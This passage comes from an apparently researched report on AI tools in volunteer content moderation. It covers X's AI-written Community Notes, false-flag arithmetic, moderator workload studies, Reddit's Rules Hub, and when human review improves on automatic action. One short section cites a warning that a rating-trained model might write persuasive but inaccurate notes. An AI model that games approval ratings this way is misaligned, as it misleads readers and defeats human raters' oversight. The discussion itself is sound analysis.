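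The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes, describe and evaluate it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown to the public. A model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of the chatbot Grok then research each post and draft notes, unless they find that the post needs none or that good sources are lacking. Other models reject weak drafts, and a final one monitors the early ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly.

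### Persuasive drafts

A high helpfulness score means that people with different views approved of a note, but they could all be wrong. Li, De and colleagues warned that a model trained to win good ratings might learn to write notes that look neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate. They expected this danger to grow as models became better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

One of the Community Writer's two writing models had extra training on what people had previously found helpful, and another model discards drafts that people are unlikely to rate as helpful. Miller and colleagues measured how often raters approved the notes, how quickly the notes appeared and how many people saw them, but not how many were true.

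In a three-month field test for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right.

Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources (58 per cent of favourable ratings, compared with 51 per cent for human notes). They also less often criticised them as argumentative or biased (15 per cent of critical ratings, compared with 22). They called the AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24 and 23 per cent of critical ratings). These ratings would miss any errors that raters did not notice, but the preference seems to come from sourcing and tone more than from any visible difference in accuracy. It had some basis,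 because the news sites that the AI cited did score better on independent measures of reliability.

Raters do catch some serious mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, although he was then serving his second term. Raters kept it from appearing. In October 2025, an AI-written note misdated a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the screenshots and later deleted it.

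The Community Writer now includes a check that should catch this type of error. If a note says that a picture or video comes from another occasion, the cited source must contain exactly the same picture or video. The case is a reminder to moderation teams that a draft can do harm before anyone acts on it. If a co-administrator passed the report about Arjun to a neighbour, the accusation would circulate whatever the administrator decided.

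### Notes that nobody needed

The most common complaint about AI notes, that the note was not needed, is closer to the banter example. In Li and Bakker's test, 37 per cent of critical ratings of AI notes included this complaint, compared with 26 per cent for human notes on the same posts. This was often because the AI had mistaken a joke, satire or an opinion for a factual claim. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having their system consider the post's author and other people's reactions, and by adding a separate step to decide whether to write a note at all. The system used Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model might do better.

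The same complaint appears in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, of 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. One note correctly identified the origin of a cartoon character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Such notes can pass a careful fact-check because every statement in them may be true. Similarly, an administrator who checked only whether Arjun had sent the 12 messages would approve the report because he had sent them.

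Raters approved 26 per cent of the AI-written notes that mentioned satire or jokes, compared with 7 per cent of the human-written ones. Many of these notes may only have labelled a post as a joke, which is useful when the AI has recognised it as one.

### Overloaded raters

Li, De and colleagues also feared that AI could propose more notes than volunteers could judge. R Street Institute found that 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes were already waiting for more ratings, some because only one political side had supported them. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times. At an assumed minute and a half each, those ratings took about 6,900 hours of unpaid work.

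Even so, AI notes used raters' time more efficiently than human notes did. It took 304 ratings to produce each AI note that reached the public, compared with 908 for each human one. A higher success rate does not reduce the total workload if AI writers keep proposing more notes, so X limits them. A new AI writer must first pass automated tests on 50 notes, which check that the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that they address the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

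hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes

The total leaves out notes that too few people have rated. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and one of 20 per cent allows 500. Because the limit rises with the hit rate, developers have a reason to leave doubtful posts alone. An administrator could judge a reporting tool similarly, by counting the reports that led to a decision she still thought right a week later, but nobody would be checking her judgement.

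The Community Writer's notes made up 41 per cent of proposals in June but received only 22 per cent of ratings, so each got about half as many ratings as the average note. Miller and colleagues present this as a saving, but it also means that fewer people examined each draft. When the deletion model is confident enough, it can withdraw a note after only three or four ratings. This spares later raters from reading bad notes, but it also gives the first few raters a lot of influence over whether a good note survives.

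Volunteers may also stop writing. In June, 42 per cent of the posts that had a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note, found it good and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer, and some volunteers may have stopped looking because the AI usually writes a note first. The R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly steady until March 2026, when AI still wrote only about an eighth of the total.

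### Correcting the draft

Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers suggest changes to an AI's draft through a feature called Collaborative Notes. An experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, other contributors rate it and comment, and Grok may then rewrite it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first three months, which produced 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

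The comments helped. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. But only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. The collaborative notes may have dealt with harder posts, since about three-quarters of those posts had attracted no other note. They also had too few raters, with a median of five, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

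Grok also used some kinds of comments much more often than others. It used 38 per cent of the comments that criticised a source. More than a fifth of all comments were about whether the post needed a note at all. Grok rarely acted on those, although notes tended to improve when it did. The administrator could have the same trouble with the report on Arjun. If she replied that the two men were joking, the AI might add the date and change "hostile" to "heated", when it should withdraw the report.

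*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* tested the reverse order, in which 893 participants wrote their own notes and GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or restated it. Participants were less inclined to engage with the counterarguments, but those who did were the most likely to improve their notes. One participant kept the same position but borrowed some of the AI's wording, so a person's text can pick up an AI's language even when the person writes first. The researchers measured how helpful other people found the notes, so the study doesn't show whether the feedback also changed what the writers believed.

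## The review work that AI flags create for volunteers

To check the report on Arjun properly, an administrator would have to open the chat and read half an hour of insults about bowling. She could do that once without much trouble, but the number of times she would have to do it depends on how many messages the system flags. If few messages break a rule, most of those flags can easily be wrong.

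### Why rare violations lead to false flags

Suppose a large community produces 10,000 messages a week, of which 1 per cent, or 100, break a rule. Its AI system catches 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other messages. That makes 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the 575 flags are correct. At 30 seconds per flag, volunteers need 4.8 hours a week to review them all.

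The cause is the same as in the neighbourhood group. The system is 16 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless message, but harmless messages outnumber violations by 99 to 1. In general,

share of flags that are right = (v × r) ÷ (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

where v is the share of messages that break a rule, r is recall and f is the share of harmless messages that the system wrongly flags.

Catching more violations would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even with perfect recall, only 100 of 595 flags, or 17 per cent, would be right. Reducing f, the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, would help much more. If f were 0.5 per cent, the system would produce about 130 flags a week, 62 per cent of them right, and the review would take 65 minutes. At least half the flags would be right only if f were about 0.8 per cent or lower. Perspective exceeded that rate on both sets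 of comments in Hartmann and colleagues' audit.

The amount of review work depends mainly on how much people write, so better behaviour would not save the volunteers much work either. If members broke the rules half as often, the first system would still produce about 538 flags a week, because nearly all of its flags come from harmless messages.

Reviewing flags takes less time than reading every message, which would take nearly 14 hours a week at five seconds each. But moderators of large communities seldom read everything. They rely heavily on members' reports, so an AI that finds unreported violations adds to their work. There may be many such violations. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites an estimate that Reddit's moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments.

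### How moderators work through a queue

Thirty seconds per flag is an assumption, and actual times vary widely. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey of 110 Reddit moderators, one said their queue usually had fewer than 150 items, which they could clear in under ten minutes. That is about four seconds per item, which may be enough for obvious spam.

Many items take longer to review. More than 84 per cent of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation, the author's history or earlier decisions. One moderator of a book subreddit searched the web to check whether a cover was real. Newer versions of Reddit show some context beside the queue, but moderators who used them still looked elsewhere for it.

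A minority of slow cases can take up most of the review time. If three-quarters of the 575 flags took four seconds each and the rest took two minutes each, the quick ones would take less than half an hour in total and the slow ones 4.8 hours.

About half the moderators who used the queue worked straight through it, at least sometimes. Some started with the newest items to catch arguments in progress, while others thought it fairer to start with the oldest. Some dealt first with posts that a filter had hidden, because a legitimate post stays invisible until somebody releases it. Others prioritized members' reports, which they thought were more likely to point to real problems. One moderator, who compared the queue to a set of smoke alarms, looked first for several items from the same thread, since these probably meant a more serious problem.

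The order of the review queue matters most when a volunteer runs out of time. If an AI added 495 false flags to a queue she read from top to bottom, a member's report of a threat could end up behind dozens of harmless jokes. A separate list for members' reports would avoid this, but she would still have to decide how much time to give each list.

More moderators can share the work, but they sometimes duplicate it. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had experienced what Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call a "collision", in which two moderators handle the same item without realising it. Most said this was rare or occasional. Many of those who had frequent collisions belonged to large teams, and one complained that this wasted time when the team already had a backlog. Fifty-eight per cent said they consulted other moderators during reviews, and some leave a difficult item for a colleague. "Better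 to wait than to act too fast and regret it," one explained. Under a propose-only design, the message normally stays up while it awaits review.

### Hours, removals and reasons for quitting

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) gives the best estimate of how much time Reddit's moderators spend on moderation. The researchers collected private moderation logs from 126 subreddits, covering more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. The logs recorded when each action ended but not when it began, so the researchers measured its length as the time since the moderator's previous action, as long as that was no more than a minute. Using public data on other moderators to extend the result to the whole site, they estimated that volunteers spent at least 466 hours a day on moderation in 2020, worth $3.4 million a year at the median rate for American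 freelancers doing similar work.

The median moderator in the sample spent ten seconds a day moderating, while the busiest tenth spent between three and 40 minutes a day and did 68 per cent of the work. The example's 4.8 hours a week comes to 41 minutes a day, so a volunteer who took on all of it would do slightly more than the busiest moderators in the logs. Even with the more accurate system, she would spend about nine minutes a day, which would put her in the busiest tenth.

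Moderators report much longer hours. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 57 of 110 moderators said they spent at least six hours a week on moderation. Committed moderators were probably more likely to respond. The survey also covered all their moderation work, whereas the logs exclude time spent answering members' messages, debating decisions with colleagues and building bots.

The 466 hours also largely exclude careful checking, which a propose-only design depends on. Li, Hecht and Chancellor replaced any gap of more than a minute between logged actions with the moderator's median time for the same type of action. If a moderator spent ten minutes reading a member's history before removing a comment, that work might therefore count as a few seconds.

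Reddit's more recent figures cover removals rather than hours. According to the French technology site Next, which cites the company's transparency report, 154 million posts and comments were removed between July and December 2025. Volunteer moderators made 52.7 per cent of the removals, Reddit's own teams 44.7 per cent and automated moderation 2.5 per cent.

The last figure probably understates how much software removed. To account for their share by hand, Reddit's teams would have had to remove about 370,000 items a day, so they must have relied heavily on automated tools. The volunteers' share may also include posts that Automoderator removed under their rules, so it is safer to read the 52.7 per cent as removals that volunteers were responsible for than as removals they made by hand. In the older logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, bots carried out 44 per cent of all approvals and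 removals.

The 154 million removals equalled about 7 per cent of the 2.2 billion posts and comments added in the same six months. If 7 per cent of the messages in the example broke a rule, the first system would produce about 1,025 flags a week. More than half would be correct, but reviewing them would take 8.5 hours. When more messages break the rules, a larger share of flags is correct, but volunteers have more flags to review.

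Lack of time is also one of the reasons volunteers become distressed. *Why Do Volunteer Content Moderators Quit?* (2022), a survey led by Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez, examined why people had stopped moderating Facebook groups and subreddits. It traced distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and having too little time. The University of Michigan's *Online content moderators likely to experience burnout, U-M study suggests* adds daily exposure to toxic behaviour to these causes. An accurate AI might save moderators some time, but it would do little to stop team leaders from mistreating them.

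An AI could also reduce moderators' exposure to abuse by rewording it, but the one experiment covered here gives little reason to expect this to reduce their fatigue. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people acted as moderators of a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. Some read the original text. Others read versions that hid the target of the abuse, softened the wording or did both, and they could click to see the original. This second group said in interviews that the changes protected them, but they were no less tired and felt no better afterwards than those who read the originals.

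Their accuracy was similar too, between 75 and 80 per cent in every group, but they rated the comments as less severe. An administrator who read a tactful AI summary of an insult might also underestimate how much it had hurt the recipient. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found that only a few recent studies had tried to measure or improve reviewers' well-being, and that researchers disagreed about what to measure.

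### Looking for posts written by AI

Moderators now also have to look for posts written by AI. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who helps moderate r/AskHistorians, describes the effect on her team in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). The subreddit requires detailed, reliable answers, which take time to write. An AI can produce a plausible answer in seconds, and early answers get more votes, so the team removes AI-generated answers to leave room for experts. Its moderators now have to judge whether a person wrote an answer, as well as whether the author knows the subject.

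Gilbert writes that the team has sometimes banned real people it mistook for bots, and that some people left the community after false accusations. Members also accuse one another, and one of the accused was a famous historian. According to Gilbert, the targets are often people with disabilities or people learning English. The team removes public accusations and hears appeals, both of which take more time. Gilbert gives no figures for the hours involved, and her article argues for more support for moderators, but it is a first-hand account of work that hardly existed before late 2022.

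The task is also difficult because AI-written answers are rare. Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of Reddit's content is AI-generated. At that rate, a moderator or detector that caught 80 per cent of AI-written answers and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of human ones would, in 1,000 answers, correctly identify 40 and falsely accuse about 48 people. A suspected AI answer is also harder to check than an insult, because the conversation may contain nothing that proves who wrote the answer.

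### What volunteers did after bots arrived

Volunteer moderators can end up with more work after bots take over routine tasks. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2024) examined 156 subreddits and found that after communities adopted bots, their human moderators did 20.9 per cent more policing, mainly of subjective rules. In larger communities, moderators also gave members more explanations and suggestions.

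Qinglai He had moderated r/dataisbeautiful, a subreddit for charts, whose first rule required high quality. In *Man or Machine?* (Becker, 2022), she said that bots could handle only simple, objective tasks and that her team mostly didn't use them to judge quality. She said bots took over repetitive work and volunteers used the time for cases that needed judgement.

The rise in activity does not establish that volunteers worked longer hours. A moderator who stops deleting obvious spam could handle more difficult posts in the same time, or those posts could take up more of her evening. But volunteers were more likely to stay after the bots arrived. They may have found the new mix of work more rewarding, even if there was no less of it. That would fit the Jigsaw study, in which moderators found explaining the rules rewarding.

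Subreddits generally choose when to adopt a bot, and a team might do so as its community is growing or as keen new moderators join. He and colleagues used statistical methods to isolate the bots' effect, but these provide weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would. They submitted the paper in January 2021, so the bots predate today's language models.

The bots in He and colleagues' study finished some tasks themselves. An AI that only suggested removing spam would leave every item for a volunteer to review, and the volunteer would then have less time for explanations. The gains in the study may therefore depend on delegation that a propose-only design rules out.

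### Helping people before they post

Moderators would also have less to review if fewer people broke the rules. Reddit's Post Guidance feature lets moderators write rules that apply while someone is drafting a post. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title has to end with a question mark. If a draft title doesn't, the author sees a message and cannot submit the post until it does. The feature looks for character patterns, as Automoderator does, and does not use a language model.

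In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested the Post Guidance feature with 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. They switched it on for a random half and followed each person for 28 days. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit, and the subreddits had chosen to take part.

| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
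|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

The feature reduced the number of posts submitted by 13 per cent, but slightly more posts stayed up because the number taken down fell from about 30,200 to 22,000. Automoderator removed 34.9 per cent fewer items, and members reported 9.4 per cent fewer. Moderators review both removed and reported items, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that moderators' workload fell, although nobody measured how long they spent reviewing.

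Moderators' own removals rose by 2.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7 per cent more items when the feature was on. That comparison is less reliable, because the feature affected who submitted a post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that it discouraged some people from posting and showed others how to evade the filters. Someone who learns that a word is banned can put a full stop in the middle of it.

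Post Guidance therefore seems to have reduced the routine checking of automated removals and members' reports, but not the number of posts that moderators had to remove themselves. Its effect also varied widely, and the number of posts that stayed up rose most in subreddits that wrote many rules or already relied heavily on Automoderator.

The feature shifts some of the work to the person writing the post, who often has information that a moderator lacks. If a similar tool prompted the neighbour to say whether his joke about the councillor was campaigning, he could answer without reading three days of complaints about water. He could add a laughing face or leave out the line about voting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a language model could apply vaguer rules, such as "be kind", but warn that moderators would lose some of their precise control over what triggers a message. A false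 alarm would briefly irritate the writer, or deprive the group of a harmless post if he gave up.

### The cost of careful checking

A propose-only design relies on a volunteer to catch the AI's mistakes, but to do so she has to spend some of the time the AI was meant to save. This is how long the flags from the two example systems would take each week:

| Time spent on each flag | 575 flags | 130 flags |
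|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, for a glance | 38 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 30 seconds, to read the message | 4.8 hours | 65 minutes |
| 2 minutes, to read the conversation too | 19 hours | 4.3 hours |

Greater accuracy helps a good deal, but careful checks on the 130 flags would take almost as long as brief checks on the 575.

Suppose an administrator gets 130 flags a week, about 50 of them wrong. If she accepts half of the wrong flags after a glance but only a sixth after reading the conversation, reading would reduce the number of harmless messages she deletes each week from about 25 to about eight. It would also take her about 4.2 extra hours, or roughly 15 minutes for each wrongful deletion it prevented. That might seem excessive for a joke that she could restore if the writer complained, but more reasonable before banning somebody from a support group.

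Those acceptance rates are invented. Research on how moderators' undercorrection changes with the time they spend on each item is hard to find, and so is direct evidence that tired moderators accept more wrong suggestions. Park and colleagues measured tiredness, but they did so to compare different versions of the comments, not to compare tired reviewers with rested ones. The claim that long queues make volunteers less careful is therefore an inference. It is plausible because some moderators complain of backlogs, and some people in other fields, when tired, look only at what an AI has highlighted.

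Tiredness may lead an administrator to reject the AI's flags as well as accept them. She may start dismissing them unread if 14 per cent are right, or approving them unread if 95 per cent are right.

Researchers could test this with existing Reddit moderation data. Li, Hecht and Chancellor's method identifies long runs of decisions, and Alipour and colleagues' logs show which decisions another moderator reversed. If other moderators reversed decisions made late in a long run more often than earlier ones, fatigue would be a likely cause. The test would miss mistakes that nobody noticed. It would also have to compare similar items, because moderators might leave their hardest cases until last.

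Some Facebook groups use a setting called Post Approvals, which holds every post until a moderator approves it. According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, it reduced low-quality posts, but moderators of very active groups had to organise shifts around the clock to keep up. A propose-only AI would create less work, since people would review only what it flagged. But if a group also hid flagged messages until someone had checked them, its volunteers would face the same pressure to be available at all hours.

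Four moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey avoided the queue altogether. One of them ran two subreddits with millions of members each and left most of the moderation to Automoderator and custom AI tools. This moderator's advice was to "automate moderation away" and spend the time building the community.

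## Letting AI act within rules that volunteers set

The moderator who advised others to "automate moderation away" relied on delegated action. A team might prefer delegation even if it trusted its own judgement more than any AI's. Under a propose-only design, the same few people make hundreds of small decisions a week, often in a few seconds each. A team that writes a rule can spend an evening debating it and then apply it to every later case.

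Delegation is also faster, and some harm is done before anyone could review it. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Reddit's changelogs, records that by September the company was delaying reply notifications by a few seconds in communities that use its content filters. If a filter removes an abusive reply in those seconds, faster than any volunteer could read it and approve the removal, the recipient never gets the notification.

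A volunteer must read an insult before approving its removal. In Park and colleagues' experiment, softer wording did not make reviewers less tired, but they may never see a comment that software deletes outright. Administrators who want AI to send warnings because they fear members' replies would have a better answer for an angry member, since they approved the rule but not the individual warning.

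Volunteers would still have control, but they would exercise it when writing and testing rules, and later when reading the records and hearing appeals. Appeals suit this design fairly well because someone whose harmless post disappears has a reason to complain, provided they know it is gone.

### What volunteers already delegate

Reddit's moderators have accepted automatic removals on a very large scale. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, Reddit attributes more than 81 million removals to moderators and says that automated systems, such as Automoderator, handled 68.6 per cent of them, which is about 56 million, or 300,000 a day. Reviewing each of these for only four seconds would take volunteers about 336 hours a day, while all their moderation in 2020 took an estimated 466 hours a day. Many of these removals probably needed little judgement, since the total includes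 badly formatted and off-topic posts.

Automatic removal can be heavily used and still make many mistakes. At Mod World, an event for moderators in October 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Automoderator blocks 30 per cent of posts by new users and that the vast majority of those posts are fine. Search Engine Journal's *At Mod World, Reddit's CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons*, whose author runs a Reddit marketing agency, reports the figure without explaining how Reddit measured it, and Huffman was arguing for a replacement. But if "vast majority" means 80 per cent, Automoderator wrongly blocks 24 of every 100 posts by new users.

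Moderators may put up with this because strict limits on new accounts keep out spam and mostly burden people who do not yet belong to the community. A newcomer whose first post vanishes can easily give up without telling anyone. Volunteers' long acceptance of automatic action is therefore better evidence that it saves them work than that it treats members fairly.

Wikipedia's volunteers have also let software act alone for well over a decade. ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers run on the English edition, undoes edits that a machine-learning model scores as probable vandalism. Its operators decide what share of good edits they are willing to let it revert by mistake, then set the score threshold to stay within that limit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, later built Automoderator, which does similar work on other language editions and is unrelated to Reddit's tool. Each edition's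 editors decide whether to turn it on and how cautious it should be.

An error limit of this kind can sound stricter than it is. In the community with 10,000 messages a week, 100 of which break a rule, a system allowed to wrongly remove one harmless message in 1,000 will remove about ten a week. If it also catches 40 of the 100 violations at this threshold, one removal in five is a mistake, even though the system leaves 99.9 per cent of harmless messages alone. A team that sets such a limit needs to know both the share of harmless messages removed and the share of removals that are mistakes.

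### Reddit's Rules Hub

On 5 August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, in which a large language model applies rules that moderators write in ordinary prose. Unlike Automoderator, it checks whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* cites Huffman as saying that Automoderator is hard to learn and maintain, and that very few people on a moderation team could understand it.

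Suppose the residents in the councillor example use a subreddit. A moderator first writes the rule, perhaps "No campaigning for or against a party or candidate. Complaints about local services are fine, however sarcastic." The second sentence would be very hard to express as a keyword pattern. She then chooses whether to have Rules Hub enforce the rule or leave it to people. Before switching the rule on, she can test it on older posts. If it catches complaints from the last water cut, she can reword it and try again.

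She also decides what happens when a new post seems to break the rule. Reddit's announcement, which Hutchinson (2026) quotes in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, lists three options. They would affect the joke about the councillor as follows, if the model mistook it for campaigning:

| Setting | What happens to the joke | If no moderator looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Send to queue | It stays visible and appears in the moderation queue | It stays up |
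| Filter | It disappears from view and waits in the queue | It stays hidden |
| Remove | It disappears | It stays removed |

Only the first setting limits Rules Hub to proposing actions. A cautious team could send suspected campaigning to the queue and remove home addresses at once.

After the system acts, moderators can read logs of why it did so and see figures on how each rule is performing. They can use the logs to find mistakes that nobody has appealed. But if the model writes the reason itself, a moderator who reads only the log is in much the same position as the administrator who read only the report on Arjun.

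A test on old posts can expose a badly worded rule, but a small test is poor evidence about rare mistakes. If the moderator checks 50 posts that the rule would have removed and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent. At that rate, about one in 20 such checks would find no errors. She would need to check about 300 removals and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Even then, an election or a new nickname could make next month's posts unlike the old ones. To find out what the rule misses, she would also have to read posts that it did not catch.

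More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by August, when Reddit opened it to all new communities. The company said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to Releasebot, Reddit extended access in September to communities with no Automoderator rules and to moderators who had signed up for early access. It also improved the model to cover more kinds of rules. Rules Hub and two other systems are eventually to take over Automoderator's enforcement work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit has promised not to change existing arrangements until it has tested replacements with moderators.

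Some moderators were unimpressed. Scott reports in *Reddit mods* that one wrote on r/modnews, where Reddit announces changes to its moderation tools, that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, and called Automoderator "load bearing". Scott also reports that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded in reply that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automoderator, but said that migration was still the goal. The article is a short news brief that credits an AI as co-author, and a couple of hostile comments are not enough to show what most moderators think.

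The figure of two rules out of eight also measures coverage, and the moderator may have had no complaint about how Rules Hub applied those two. Independent figures on how often Rules Hub makes mistakes are hard to find. Language models often disagreed with moderators' final decisions in Alipour and colleagues' test, but those models were smaller and saw only one comment at a time.

### Enforcement that volunteers do not set

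Rules Hub is separate from the site-wide AI enforcement that Reddit described in July 2026. Volunteers don't write that system's rules or choose its thresholds. According to Next, the system examines accounts from the moment people create them, uses language models to detect coordinated spam, and removes 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Reddit says its automated systems can act on hate speech and violent messages in less than five seconds. It claims that this has cut users' exposure to such content by 40 per cent and that false positives have fallen by more than 40 per cent.

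The speed supports the case for automatic action, since no team of volunteers could match it. The fall in false positives is harder to interpret without a starting rate, because a 40 per cent fall could be from 10 per cent to 6 or from 1 per cent to 0.6. In the weeks before Next's article, more and more users asked on r/reddithelp about automated decisions, although complaints alone cannot show how many of those decisions were wrong.

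A volunteer team can reword a Rules Hub rule that matches the wrong posts, or send its matches to the queue instead. But if the sitewide system removes a harmless post, the team has to raise it with the company. Reddit's results therefore offer some evidence about speed, but little about how well volunteers can control an AI through their own rules.

### Marking out where a model can be trusted

Before language models could apply a rule written in prose, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to limit a model that moderators could not fully trust, in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Moderators specify in advance the kinds of content on which they find the model reliable, and its decisions take effect only on that content. Everything else can go to a person or another system. The researchers had once let a version of their own model report toxic comments on a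 subreddit, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

In their experiment, the software acted only when a message contained a word from a keyword list and the model also classified the message as toxic. Suppose a group trusts a toxicity model on messages that contain the word "idiot". If a neighbour writes "I'm an idiot, I left the tap running", the message stays up as long as the model classifies it as non-toxic, whereas a plain keyword rule would remove it. The joke about the councillor stays up even if the model wrongly classifies it as toxic, because it contains none of the listed words.

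Lai and colleagues recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk to play the part of moderators. Participants searched a collection of comments for a word, looked at the results and decided whether to trust the model on comments that contained it. Depending on their group, they could also see the model's predictions or explanations of how it worked. The study used two models, one trained on the same kind of data that participants were moderating and one trained on different data.

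Adding the participants' rules made both models more precise. The first model already did better than plain keyword rules, and the combination did better still. The second model improved, but not enough to beat the keyword rules. Explanations helped people find good rules more efficiently.

Lai and colleagues prioritized precision because they assumed that volunteers have too little time to find every violation. Under the same arrangement, a home address that contained none of the listed words would stay up. The participants were also crowdworkers with no community of their own, and the models rated general toxicity. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and Rules Hub lets a team set limits by choosing which rules to automate instead of listing words. But the second model's results are still a warning for such a team, because careful limits did not make up for a model that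 was a poor fit for the community.

### When review improves on automatic action

Suppose an AI decides to delete a number of messages, and a share e of those decisions is wrong. (This is the share written as w in the earlier formula for accuracy.) If the AI acts alone, the error rate is e. If an administrator reviews every decision first, she accepts a share u of the wrong ones and rejects a share o of the right ones, where u and o are the undercorrection and overcorrection rates. The error rate is then

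(e × u) + ((1 − e) × o)

Review helps when this is less than e. Subtracting e × u from both sides gives

(1 − e) × o < e × (1 − u)

The left side is the share of mistakes that the administrator adds, and the right side is the share that she prevents. Suppose she catches half of the AI's mistakes. If 20 per cent of its decisions are wrong, review helps as long as she rejects fewer than 12.5 per cent of the right ones. If only 1 per cent are wrong, she can reject no more than about 0.5 per cent of the right ones, or one in 200. The limit on o also depends on how many wrong decisions she accepts:

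| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Limit if she accepts 20% of wrong decisions | Limit if she accepts 50% | Limit if she accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The hypothetical administrator accepts a third of wrong suggestions and rejects a sixth of right ones, so her review improves on automatic deletion only when more than 20 per cent of the suggestions are wrong. With the neighbourhood group's threshold at 0.8, exactly 20 per cent were wrong, and deleting all 15 flagged messages without her review would have been equally accurate. With the threshold at 0.5, automatic deletion would have been right only 30 per cent of the time, and her review raised that to 72 per cent.

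Review helped substantially in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Accepting every scored suggestion would have been right 43 per cent of the time, whereas participants averaged 66 to 68 per cent. If reviewers made errors at the rates typical of the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study, review would improve on any AI that was wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, though neither study involved moderation.

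The Next Web cites Wharton School research in which people accepted an AI's output 80 per cent of the time. That figure cannot be used as u, because if an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer who rejects every mistake and nothing else will also accept 80 per cent of its output.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a is the harm of a wrongful deletion and b the harm of leaving up a violation, review helps when

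(1 − e) × o × b < e × (1 − u) × a

Suppose a support group thinks it five times as bad to delete a harmless post as to leave up a rude one. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches half its mistakes, the limit on o rises from about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. For threats, the group might think it ten times as bad to leave one up as to delete a harmless message. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the limit then falls from 12.5 to 1.25 per cent.

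The condition also doesn't measure how long a real violation stays up before the administrator approves its deletion. How much this delay matters depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the harm. A moderator can restore a harmless message that was wrongly deleted, but she can't undo the harm once 400 neighbours have seen someone's home address. This favours deleting addresses first and reviewing the deletions later. A wrongful ban is harder to put right than a wrongful deletion, because the person may leave for good before anyone hears an appeal.

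The administrator's own error rates may change too. If only one decision in 100 is wrong, she may stop looking for mistakes, which would raise u just when she has the least room for error. Finally, a group may care who makes a decision as well as whether it is right, as one WhatsApp administrator's fear of "AI censorship" suggests.

### Context, accountability and gradual widening

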